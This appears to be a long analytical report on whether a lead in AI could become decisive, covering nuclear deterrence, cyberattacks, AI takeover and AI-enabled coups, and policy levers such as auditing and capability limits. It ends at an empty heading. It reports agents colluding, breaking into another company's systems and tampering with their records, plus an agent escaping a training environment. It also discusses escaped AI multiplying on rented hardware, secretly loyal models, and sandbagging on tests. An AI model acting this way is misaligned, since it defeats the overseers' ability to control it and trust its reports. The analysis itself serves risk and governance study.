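Submarines make the first approach very difficult. They can stay underwater for months in an ocean of tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers have to listen for vessels built to be almost silent. AI might detect them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, perhaps including underwater drones. But a rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

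One surviving submarine could be enough to retaliate, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker has the same independent chance p of destroying each of n submarines, its chance of destroying them all is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

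In practice, the chances of finding each submarine would not be independent, because a new detection method might find all of them, and one undiscovered decoy technique might hide several.

AI is better suited to finding missile launchers that travel by road. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could use them to shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. But hiding launchers does not require advanced AI. A defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys, move at night or under cloud, and drive faster. It may therefore keep its deterrent even if it falls much further behind in AI than would be safe in other kinds of war.

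An attacker also cannot rehearse the whole attack against its real target. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's assessment that it had found every enemy weapon and identified every decoy. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such an assessment without question, let alone act on it.

### Cyberattacks and missile defence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible. Such a strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

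Computer networks may be the weakest point in a country's ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves suggest that a cyberattack might be the most plausible way to disable it. A bunker 700 metres underground may protect leaders from an attack, but they still need a working network to send orders. An AI that was much better at hacking could also prepare a cyberattack without building anything a satellite could see.

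But cyberattacks have the same rehearsal problem, because an attacker can't try its malware on the real network without risking discovery. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in wars involving countries with leading cyber forces. That record comes from human hackers and weaker AI, so it is weaker evidence about a much more capable system.

Secret access to a rival's network is also hard to use as a threat. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which a country can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which lose their value once a rival knows about them. A country could display a working missile defence and demand concessions. But if it announced that it had hacked its rival's launch system, the rival would start looking for the intrusion. A leader that relied on hacking might therefore have to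 attack to get any benefit from its lead.

Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could improve missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Rivals would probably see the factories and interceptors being built. Binder estimates that even a fully automated economy would take several years to double its total production for the first time. If so, rivals would have time to prepare countermeasures.

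An attacker could combine all three methods, so that none would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose that a rival has 1,000 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them. If a cyberattack blocks half of the remaining launches and missile defence stops 80 percent of the rest, the number that get through is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5

Five warheads could still destroy several cities. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why combining partial advantages is attractive and why the remaining risk could still deter an attacker. Deterrence would fail against an attacker that did not mind losing those cities.

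A superintelligence might also find methods nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Still, a new method would have to work the first time against an opponent trying to stop it.

Whether the attacker succeeds may depend less on how far ahead it is at one moment than on how quickly its rivals adapt. Winter-Levy expects dangerous "windows of vulnerability" if AI improves faster than countries can protect their forces. The greatest danger may come from better analysis of intelligence that a country already collects, because rivals might not notice the improvement. But countries take a long time to test new technology and fit it into military plans, which would slow the attacker too. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States,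 China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals because they see gaps in their deterrence. An attacker would therefore face forces that were also changing.

### Why a rival might strike first

A country that expected to become defenceless would have a reason to act while it still could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on this incentive. If one country tried to build a superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Because every country would expect this response, none would try to get far ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that sabotage would cost much less than winning an AI race and be less likely to fail.

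If rivals would try to stop a leader they saw as dangerous, its lead has to become decisive before they notice the danger and act. Suppose a rival would attack once it was five levels behind, and could no longer defend itself once it was 15 behind. If the leader gains one level a month on it, the rival has ten months to act. If the leader gains five levels a month, the rival has two. Rapid or secret progress therefore helps the leader both by widening the gap and by leaving rivals less time to respond.

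Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the plan could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it. Bombing a large data centre does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. As hardware and software improve, developers may eventually be able to pass the current frontier without a large data centre, and they could spread training across many smaller sites that would be harder to find and destroy.

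The threat could also become more dangerous over time. AI companies may use their own models to fix security flaws, which would make sabotage harder. If only missiles could stop a project, a rival might have to choose between accepting defeat and risking nuclear war. It might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was training there. And the threat would not deter a country that doubted its rivals would carry it out.

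Countries have fought preventive wars because they feared that a rival was gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might not destroy a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looked harmless. But leaders might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

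Fear could cause a war even if no country had a decisive lead. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides might overestimate their chances of winning, and a country that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could also make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous.

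*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that a leading actor willing to take over the world would use the first method that was almost certain to work, because rivals might catch up if it waited.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

Researchers could test whether AI that is slightly behind can defend against more advanced AI by having one model protect a realistic computer network while models from three, six and twelve months later attack it, with equal computing power on both sides. If the defender usually held out against a model six months newer, a lead of that size would not be decisive in cyberspace at the current pace of progress. If a three-month difference usually led to a complete breach, Aschenbrenner's claim would look much stronger. War games between forces using different generations of AI could extend the test to drones and intelligence analysis.

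Navies could try to find their own submarines without telling the searchers where to look. A search system that found nearly all of them, even when the crews used decoys and changed their tactics, would be a serious threat to nuclear deterrence. Governments could also hire independent teams to attack copies of their own nuclear command networks with the best available AI. If the attacks repeatedly succeeded, that would suggest that a much smaller lead in AI might be decisive, at least until engineers fixed the networks.

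For missile defence, the most useful figure is the cost of stopping one more warhead compared with the cost of adding another warhead or a convincing decoy. A poor country could keep its deterrent if decoys stayed much cheaper than interceptors, but automated factories might narrow that gap.

The speed of a rival's response may be the hardest thing to measure, because tests against a government's own forces do not show it. Researchers could still use past cases to record how long countries took to notice a new threat to their nuclear forces, agree on a countermeasure and put it into service. If this usually took years, an AI-driven advance that took only months could leave a rival exposed even if an effective countermeasure was cheap and well understood.

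## Whether the AI or the people running it would hold the advantage

A country could build AI strong enough to defeat all its rivals and still not end up in charge, because the AI might pursue its own aims or a few officials might keep it for themselves. Usually the owners of a better technology get the advantage. For example, a chess program can beat its owner in every game without gaining power over her, since it does nothing outside the game and she can close it whenever she likes.

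### What would make the lead the AI's own

An AI would hold the lead itself only if its aims conflicted with its owners'. Many copies would also have to act together, because otherwise the rest could report or stop one that misbehaved. And the owners would have to be unable to understand what the AI was doing, direct it or stop relying on it. If they could switch it off and keep using the factories and weapons it had designed, they would keep most of the lead.

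Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI would have aims of this kind. An AI that always did whatever best served a single goal would want to control almost everything, since almost any resource might help. But a system can reliably produce a result without looking for every possible way to produce it. A simple thermostat adjusts the heating, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. A thermostat that pursued its goal without limit might build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Customers would pay for the clever thermostat but not for the unlimited one, so Grace expects companies to stop well short of building systems like that.

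Grace adds that taking over the world is an absurdly difficult way to achieve most goals. For example, she would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help a little, but it is not worth the effort. This point gets weaker as an AI's lead grows, because a larger lead makes a takeover easier and safer. Grace accepts that an AI would find it easier than she would, but she objects that nobody has shown it would be easy enough to become the AI's best plan.

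Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company had assigned about 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests separately, but the agents coordinated with one another, went beyond the tests, broke into another company's systems and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. So copies of current models can cooperate against their operators' intentions and try to hide it. The incident is much weaker evidence of lasting aims, because agents trying only to finish their tests might have done the same.

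### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes that AIs with roughly human abilities have decided to work together against humanity, and considers only whether they would win.

Karnofsky assumes that training the first highly capable AI would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computation used for training could run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for roughly 300 million copies to work for a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and their research could let more of them run on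 the hardware they had. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those people even though they could not touch anything on Earth.

Chan and colleagues give a smaller estimate, 20 million expert-level researchers, but theirs is for the hardware OpenAI already has. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a much higher figure for 2030, assuming that AI by then uses computation as efficiently as the human brain. The table compares these figures with Karnofsky's count of about 5 billion people of working age.

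| Estimate | Copies or researcher equivalents | Share of working-age population |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, low | 2 million | 0.04% |
| Chan and colleagues, central | 20 million | 0.4% |
| Chan and colleagues, high | 200 million | 4% |
| Cold Takes | 300 million | 6% |
| Forethought, for 2030 | 1–10 billion | 20–200% |

Based on the 2026 figures, one company's AI would not come close to outnumbering humanity. But it would vastly outnumber the few thousand researchers at each leading AI company, who are best placed to notice that something was wrong.

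Karnofsky thinks that switching off the servers would make a takeover harder but probably not prevent it. He expects companies to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps giving it control of robots and weapons. Hostile AIs would mostly behave well in the meantime, as people planning a revolution avoid small uprisings that are sure to fail. They would then need only a modest amount of hardware that nobody could shut down, and human allies might provide it. Karnofsky calls this part of his case speculative, but much of the conclusion depends on it, because twenty million copies would be much less dangerous if the owners of their data centres could still disconnect them.

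Running only a few copies would not remove the danger if the hardware stayed available, because one escaped AI could rent or break into enough computers to multiply. The researcher Carl Shulman calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Developers now leave little hardware idle, so an escaped AI would find fewer spare computers today than after a long pause in which people kept making chips.

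### People with better tools

Grace thinks human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, and very little from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Someone twice as clever as everyone else earns a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

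This is a good objection to the idea that one AI slightly above human level would soon have technology far beyond ours. It is weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because 20 million AI researchers who share what they learn would be more like a society than a single genius. Grace allows for this, and guesses that AI would absorb knowledge and coordinate better than people do.

A large AI workforce may not build up technology for itself. Grace expects its owners to sell most of its work and keep the money, and the AIs might have no wages, property or votes. Those sales would add to what everyone can use. A company could instead keep its AI's discoveries to itself, as in Kokotajlo's model of leaks and secrets, but they would belong to the company for as long as it controlled the AI.

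People competing with a highly capable AI would have AI tools too. Grace writes that an AI making pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She concedes that an AI working alone has an advantage in quick exchanges because it does not have to stop and consult a tool. On a large project that delay hardly matters, just as getting out a calculator barely slows down someone deciding whether to buy a house. People with good tools might therefore do advanced science almost as well as independent AI.

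One reader of Grace's essay replied that if AI is better than a person, two AIs will be better than a person with an AI, and the person becomes a "third wheel". How soon that happens depends on the work. In 2026, OpenAI's staff still had to help its agents with many of their longer tasks. But companies are clearly trying to reduce the need for such help, and they now give agents long research tasks, the kind of work Grace thought people might keep.

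Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that earlier work already answers Grace's points or that a slight change to the argument avoids them. That is fair for her point about lone geniuses, which doesn't apply to Karnofsky's version. It is harder to accept when it comes to how much AI labor would serve the AI's own ends. Grace points out that there might be a great deal of AI thinking with only a tiny part of it devoted to seizing power, while Karnofsky assumes that nearly all of it would be.

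### Separate services that need not cooperate

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs to build an AI with broad aims. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating, designing and developing further services. In his account, AI research speeds up because developers have better tools for each part of it, without any system having to rewrite itself. Such services can make an agent that pursues goals, among other products, so a company could get the technology people expect from a superintelligence without putting a single AI in charge.

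If Drexler is right, a dangerous AI agent would find it much harder to gain a lead. By the time someone built one, other people would already have superintelligent-level AI services and could use them to detect it and defend themselves.

He also thinks developers can easily prevent AIs from colluding. They could ask several systems with different training and knowledge to propose answers, have others compete to find mistakes, and give none of them any memory of earlier rounds. A critic that kept quiet about another system's deception would then be relying on every other critic to do the same.

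AI companies do sell their models as services, but the technology differs from Drexler's picture in one respect. A single general model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, so a thousand apparently separate services may all run on copies of it. Sharing a model makes it more likely that every copy is hostile at once. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each run 2 million copies of their own model, and each model has an independent 10 percent chance of being hostile. On average 2 million copies are hostile, and the chance that all 20 million are is one in ten billion. If all ten companies use the same model, the average is still 2 million, but the chance that every copy is hostile rises to 10 percent.

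Real models fall somewhere in between. Different companies train them, but by similar methods and partly on each other's outputs, so they may share some faults. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AIs will not help if the AIs have more in common with one another than with us and are willing to cooperate. That is true, but different AIs could also have different goals, and an AI with no concern for people might still do better by exposing a rival's plot than by joining it. The July incident does not show whether AIs from different companies would cooperate, because all the agents were OpenAI's.

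Drexler sees little competitive pressure to let AI make strategic decisions, since people can make a few large decisions themselves without losing much time. Rendall and colleagues argue that the pressure may be strong for a weaker nuclear power that is falling behind. It might automate its launch decisions so that an attacker could not prevent retaliation, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. This pressure would be greatest where people had only minutes to decide.

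### When people stop following the research

People can own a technology and still lose the ability to direct it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026, and AI already leads part of the company's research. People there still choose most of the goals, but they see less and less of how the AI reaches those goals.

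The problem would be far worse at the scale of Chan and colleagues' estimate. If 2,000 people supervised 20 million AI researchers, each person would be responsible for 10,000 of them. In an eight-hour day, they would have just under three seconds to check each AI's full day of work. Even at the low estimate of 2 million AI researchers, they would have less than half a minute for each.

Supervisors would have to rely on summaries, samples and other AIs. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and note that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. An AI with hostile aims could use its research role to pass those aims on to its successors, and people who were out of practice might be unable to find the fault even if they knew it was there.

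The owners' position depends as much on whether they have kept a working alternative to the AI as on how well they understand it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they could have stopped at any time. A country whose power grid, factories and defences all depended on AI could not stop using it so easily, particularly if a rival kept using AI.

Speed also makes the AI harder to direct. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century of progress squeezed into ten years while people think no faster than they did, as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier. AI advisers could help, but good decisions would then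 depend on whether the advisers are trustworthy.

A company can choose to move more slowly so that people can check more of its AI's work. But once AI does everything else almost instantly, a competitor that spends a fifth as much time on human review is nearly five times as fast. Close competition may therefore make it less likely that one company gets far ahead, but more likely that all of them lose track of what their own AI is doing.

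### A few people with an obedient AI

An AI that did exactly as its owners told it could still give someone a decisive advantage over everybody else. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI takeover and human takeover as separate dangers, and they reject the common view that everything depends on whether developers can make AI do what they want. The better developers can do this, the more useful AI is to someone who wants to seize power.

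Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Grace compares AI to corporations, which pursue goals that conflict with the public's and can do far more than any individual, yet have not taken over the world. One possible reason is that corporations consist of people, who can be restrained or can walk out. A company or army staffed by AI would lack that safeguard.

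Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace staff or soldiers with AI that obeys only that leader. A developer could make AI that seems to serve its users but secretly serves one person. Or a few people could have sole use of AI much better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and designing weapons. These routes can reinforce one another. A chief executive whose obedient AI did all the research could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and the government or the army might end up using that generation.

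More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, mainly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Forethought worries that automated forces could let someone seize power without winning soldiers over. After such a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also care less about its citizens' prosperity, as governments that live on oil revenue often do.

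All of this requires AI far more capable than today's. Obedient or secretly loyal AI is most dangerous after armies and governments have adopted it widely, which will take time and a good deal of testing. Sole access to a very capable AI could become dangerous earlier because it does not require wide adoption. Whether a coup in one country led to a decisive advantage over the rest of the world would depend on how far ahead that country was.

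AI Impacts notes the objection that this danger isn't special to AI, because anything that gives people more power lets some of them impose a future that others would hate. But most technologies still leave powerful people dependent on many helpers, and AI might not.

People who used an AI to stage a coup might not stay in charge. They would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they would have few people left to check what it was doing. Forethought expects that if the AI only pretended to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a while, but the AI would then take power from the coup's leaders.

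### Outsiders with AI of their own

Both dangers grow while a company's best system is available only inside the company. When progress is fast enough, a few months of internal use can hide what would normally be years of progress, and legislators, courts and customers would be judging the company by a model that is years behind in capability. Misuse is also harder to catch when few people have access. Thousands of employees with the same system could notice misuse and report it, but a company that had automated its research might let only a few executives use its strongest model. Forethought points out that such a group could tell the model to do badly on tests to hide its capabilities from everyone else.

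Comparable AI held by others is a strong defence against a small group of people. A parliament, a rival company or a newspaper with a model nearly as good could look for the weaknesses that the group hoped to exploit and warn others about its plans. This works only if the outsiders' AI is independent. If an army bought all its AI from the leading company, and only that company's AI was good enough to inspect what it had bought, the inspection would give little assurance.

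Ten organisations with equally capable AI systems can keep one another's leaders in check, but this is a weaker defence against AI with aims of its own, because all ten systems may share a hidden fault. The organisations would be safer if some of the systems were trained differently, even if those were slightly less capable, and if people still understood enough of the research to tell when two AIs that agreed were both wrong.

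Forethought suggests that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, because behavioural tests alone may miss an AI that is faking good behaviour. Researchers could measure how well this works by secretly training a loyalty into some models and asking auditors to find it using only AI available outside the company. If auditors usually succeeded with six-month-old AI, outsiders would still have some protection when the company's internal AI was modestly ahead. But auditors who needed the company's newest model to succeed would have to trust the system they were trying to check.

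## Choices that widen or narrow a lead

A company that is three months ahead of its rivals can use the time to get further ahead, or to check its AI more carefully before it builds the next one. Governments can hold back foreign developers, their own, or both. Most of these choices narrow one gap and widen another. The table shows the likely direction of each effect, though how a company or government carries out a policy can reverse it.

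| Choice | AI's lead over its developers | Leader's lead over rivals | Lead over the rest of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Wider | Wider only if rivals speed up less | Wider |
| Merging projects | Narrower if the merged project slows down | Wider over anyone left out | Wider |
| Secrecy about models and methods | Wider, because fewer people can spot problems | Wider | Wider |
| Protecting model weights | Narrower, because escape is harder | Wider | Little change |
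| Export controls on chips | Narrower if the leader spends the extra time on safety | Wider | Little change |
| Releasing open weights | Unclear | Narrower | Narrower |
| Early access for defenders | Little change | Little change | Narrower |
| Outside auditing | Narrower | Little change if methods stay secret | Narrower |
| Agreed limits on capability or pace | Narrower | Narrower if all close rivals take part | Narrower |

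### Racing and merging

Racing between companies widens AI's lead over its developers because testing and human review are easy to cut. If all the companies cut them equally, none gains on the others, and they all understand their AI less well.

Two projects can stop racing each other by merging. Suppose two companies are level, a third is three months behind, and pooling staff and hardware makes research 1.7 times as fast. After a year at full speed, the merged project has made about 20 months of progress at the old pace and the third company has made 12, so the lead has grown from 3 months of progress to about 11. If the merged project instead keeps to the old pace and spends its spare capacity on safety, the lead stays at three months. A merger therefore makes it easier to work on safety without losing the lead, but it also makes it easier to leave everyone else behind.

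It also removes a competitor that might have kept the other in check. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026, describes preventing a concentration of power as one benefit of competition.

The largest proposed merger would include China. In *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarises a RAND paper that compares seven possible US strategies. In one, the United States leads a consortium with China that pools compute and shares control of a single effort to build safe superintelligence. That would end the race between the two leading countries, but nobody outside the consortium would have comparable AI to check its work with.

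### Secrecy, security and chips

A company can guard its model weights closely, so that rivals can't steal a finished model, and still tell the public what the model can do. People often treat protecting weights and hiding capabilities as one policy, but hiding capabilities also stops society from preparing for them.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection. This would make it harder for thieves to steal a model and for the model to escape, which would protect the leader's position and give developers more control. It would also slow the work, at least on research for which agents need the internet.

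An AI company can inform the public about its progress by publishing its models' scores, without helping rivals much. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released scores for three internal models from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Rivals cannot copy a model from its scores, though they may try harder once they know what is possible. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's scores give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that shared safety measures are more urgent.

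Research methods are harder to share safely. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment would have helped outsiders judge how fast AI was accelerating, but it might also have helped rivals.

Export controls widen the leader's lead by limiting its rivals' chips, but they may not stop a rival from training a model near the frontier. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Huawei's Horinger site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and runs at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, it could do 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days.

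Chip controls mainly limit how many experiments a rival can run and how many copies of an AI researcher it can put to work, so they would matter more once AI did most of the research. They don't affect chips a rival already owns, and a rival can partly get around them through distillation or by renting hardware abroad. Whether the controls make AI safer depends on how the leader uses its longer lead, so a government that restricts exports to let its own companies take more care also has to make sure that they do.

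### Open weights and early access

Publishing a model's weights has roughly the opposite effect to secrecy. Universities, small companies and poorer countries can run the model, and outsiders can study it without the developer's permission. A developer with a three-month lead can pause for almost three months before a follower catches up, but it gives up most of that time if it publishes its newest model, because followers can start from the same model. It also cannot take the weights back if someone later finds that the model has a dangerous ability.

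A company could instead publish each model's weights after a fixed delay, but a delay chosen today might be far too long in an intelligence explosion. At the recent pace of progress, a six-month delay would leave the public with models that can handle tasks about a third as long as the newest models can. At six times that pace, the public's models could handle tasks only about a thousandth as long.

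Giving defenders early access to a model lets them start fixing security flaws before everyone can use it. This head start lasts only until the least cautious company with a comparable model releases its own. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview came five months before a comparable open-weight model, but OpenAI began selling the similarly capable GPT-5.5 in the same month as Anthropic's release.

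A US executive order of June 2026, summarised in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), directed national security agencies to prioritise cyber defence that uses AI, set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and called for classified tests of AI models. Classified tests help the government keep up with the companies but do not inform the public. Chan and colleagues want citizens' groups to have timely access to AI that can detect and document unlawful uses of AI, which would also help guard against a government that misused its own systems. In biology, defenders need medical countermeasures as well as access to a model, so Chan and colleagues want governments to fund the countermeasures in advance.

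### Auditors and the White House accord

Auditors can partly resolve the conflict between secrecy and public knowledge by reviewing a company's confidential evidence and publishing their conclusions. Society then learns how capable the AI is without rivals learning how to build it. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company full-time. They cite the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants.

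Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes voluntary disclosure and outside evaluation. The company began publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Using several organisations should help, because an evaluator that depended on Anthropic for access might hesitate to criticise it.

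The White House accord asks less of companies but covers more of them. President Trump and the companies signed it on September 29, 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in December:

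- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. Because the leading American developers all accepted the same dates, none falls far behind the others by complying. The accord also leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law.

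But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. None of the dated commitments requires a company to reveal how much of its research AI does, so a company could comply fully while an intelligence explosion began inside it. Chinese developers are not part of the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors will be much more useful if they can see unreleased models and publish findings that the company dislikes.

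### Limits on capability

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a training environment.

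OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants companies to stop at an agreed score until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

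A limit based on perplexity has a clear advantage over one based on compute, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would not have covered most of the Claude models that McCandlish described.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures and calls perplexity an excellent research tool because it can help forecast how strong a model will be. But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and he stresses that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit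 set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have let through nearly all the progress that came from reasoning models.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (−Σ ln pᵢ) of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their scores per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second model looks better only because its tokens are shorter. Dividing by the number of characters instead and testing every model on the same hidden text would fix this, but would not address the missing reinforcement learning.

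Kaplan and OpenAI's leaders disagree more about how to measure a limit than about its aim. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he offers to work on shared measures. A limit based on several tests, including how much AI speeds up research, would be harder to evade than one based on perplexity, but also harder to agree on. Enforcement is a bigger gap in the proposal. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki had been more specific in September, when, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, he called for auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards.

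The design of the limit also determines how much of its advantage the leader keeps. Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader reaches a capability limit that lasts six months. The follower reaches the limit three months later, so the two are level when it rises. Chan and colleagues suggest another kind of limit, on how much capability may increase in a given period. The follower would then stay three months behind, but less progress would happen in those months. If the limit holds research to twice the old pace when it would otherwise run at six times the old pace, the gap falls from 18 months of old-pace progress to 6.

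A leader therefore has more to lose from a limit on capability than from a limit on speed. It would lose most if a close rival stayed outside the agreement, since that rival could overtake it in about three months. Companies might also keep buying chips during a pause and then make an unusually large jump when it ended. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours.

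### Mutual transparency in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, would include the strongest foreign rival in the agreement. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Lawfare in August that it is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to be extremely open with each other about AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Developers would have reached it in 2030 if they had kept going as fast as they could.

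The case for openness is that countries race partly because they cannot see each other's research. If they could, they would not have to assume the worst, and neither side could turn a secret intelligence explosion into a decisive lead. Kokotajlo ranks loss of control as the greatest danger, followed by concentration of power and a third world war. Openness addresses all three because it gives outsiders a chance to notice dangerous AI, a company's attempt to seize power, or an advance that might provoke a rival to attack.

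The leader would give up the most under this arrangement, because it would have to show a rival much of what keeps it ahead and could not take that knowledge back if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors might avoid this by checking how each side used its data centres without copying its algorithms. They would still have to find hidden projects, which gets harder as AI needs less hardware. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop tools now for verifying such agreements, because there may be no time to do so once progress accelerates.

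Kokotajlo told Lawfare he may regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He thinks a deal is more likely if the United States has already put a good version of the rules into effect at home, where demand for regulation does not depend on China. People wary of China often say instead that the United States cannot restrain its own companies until China does the same. Kokotajlo was encouraged that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

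### Keeping options open

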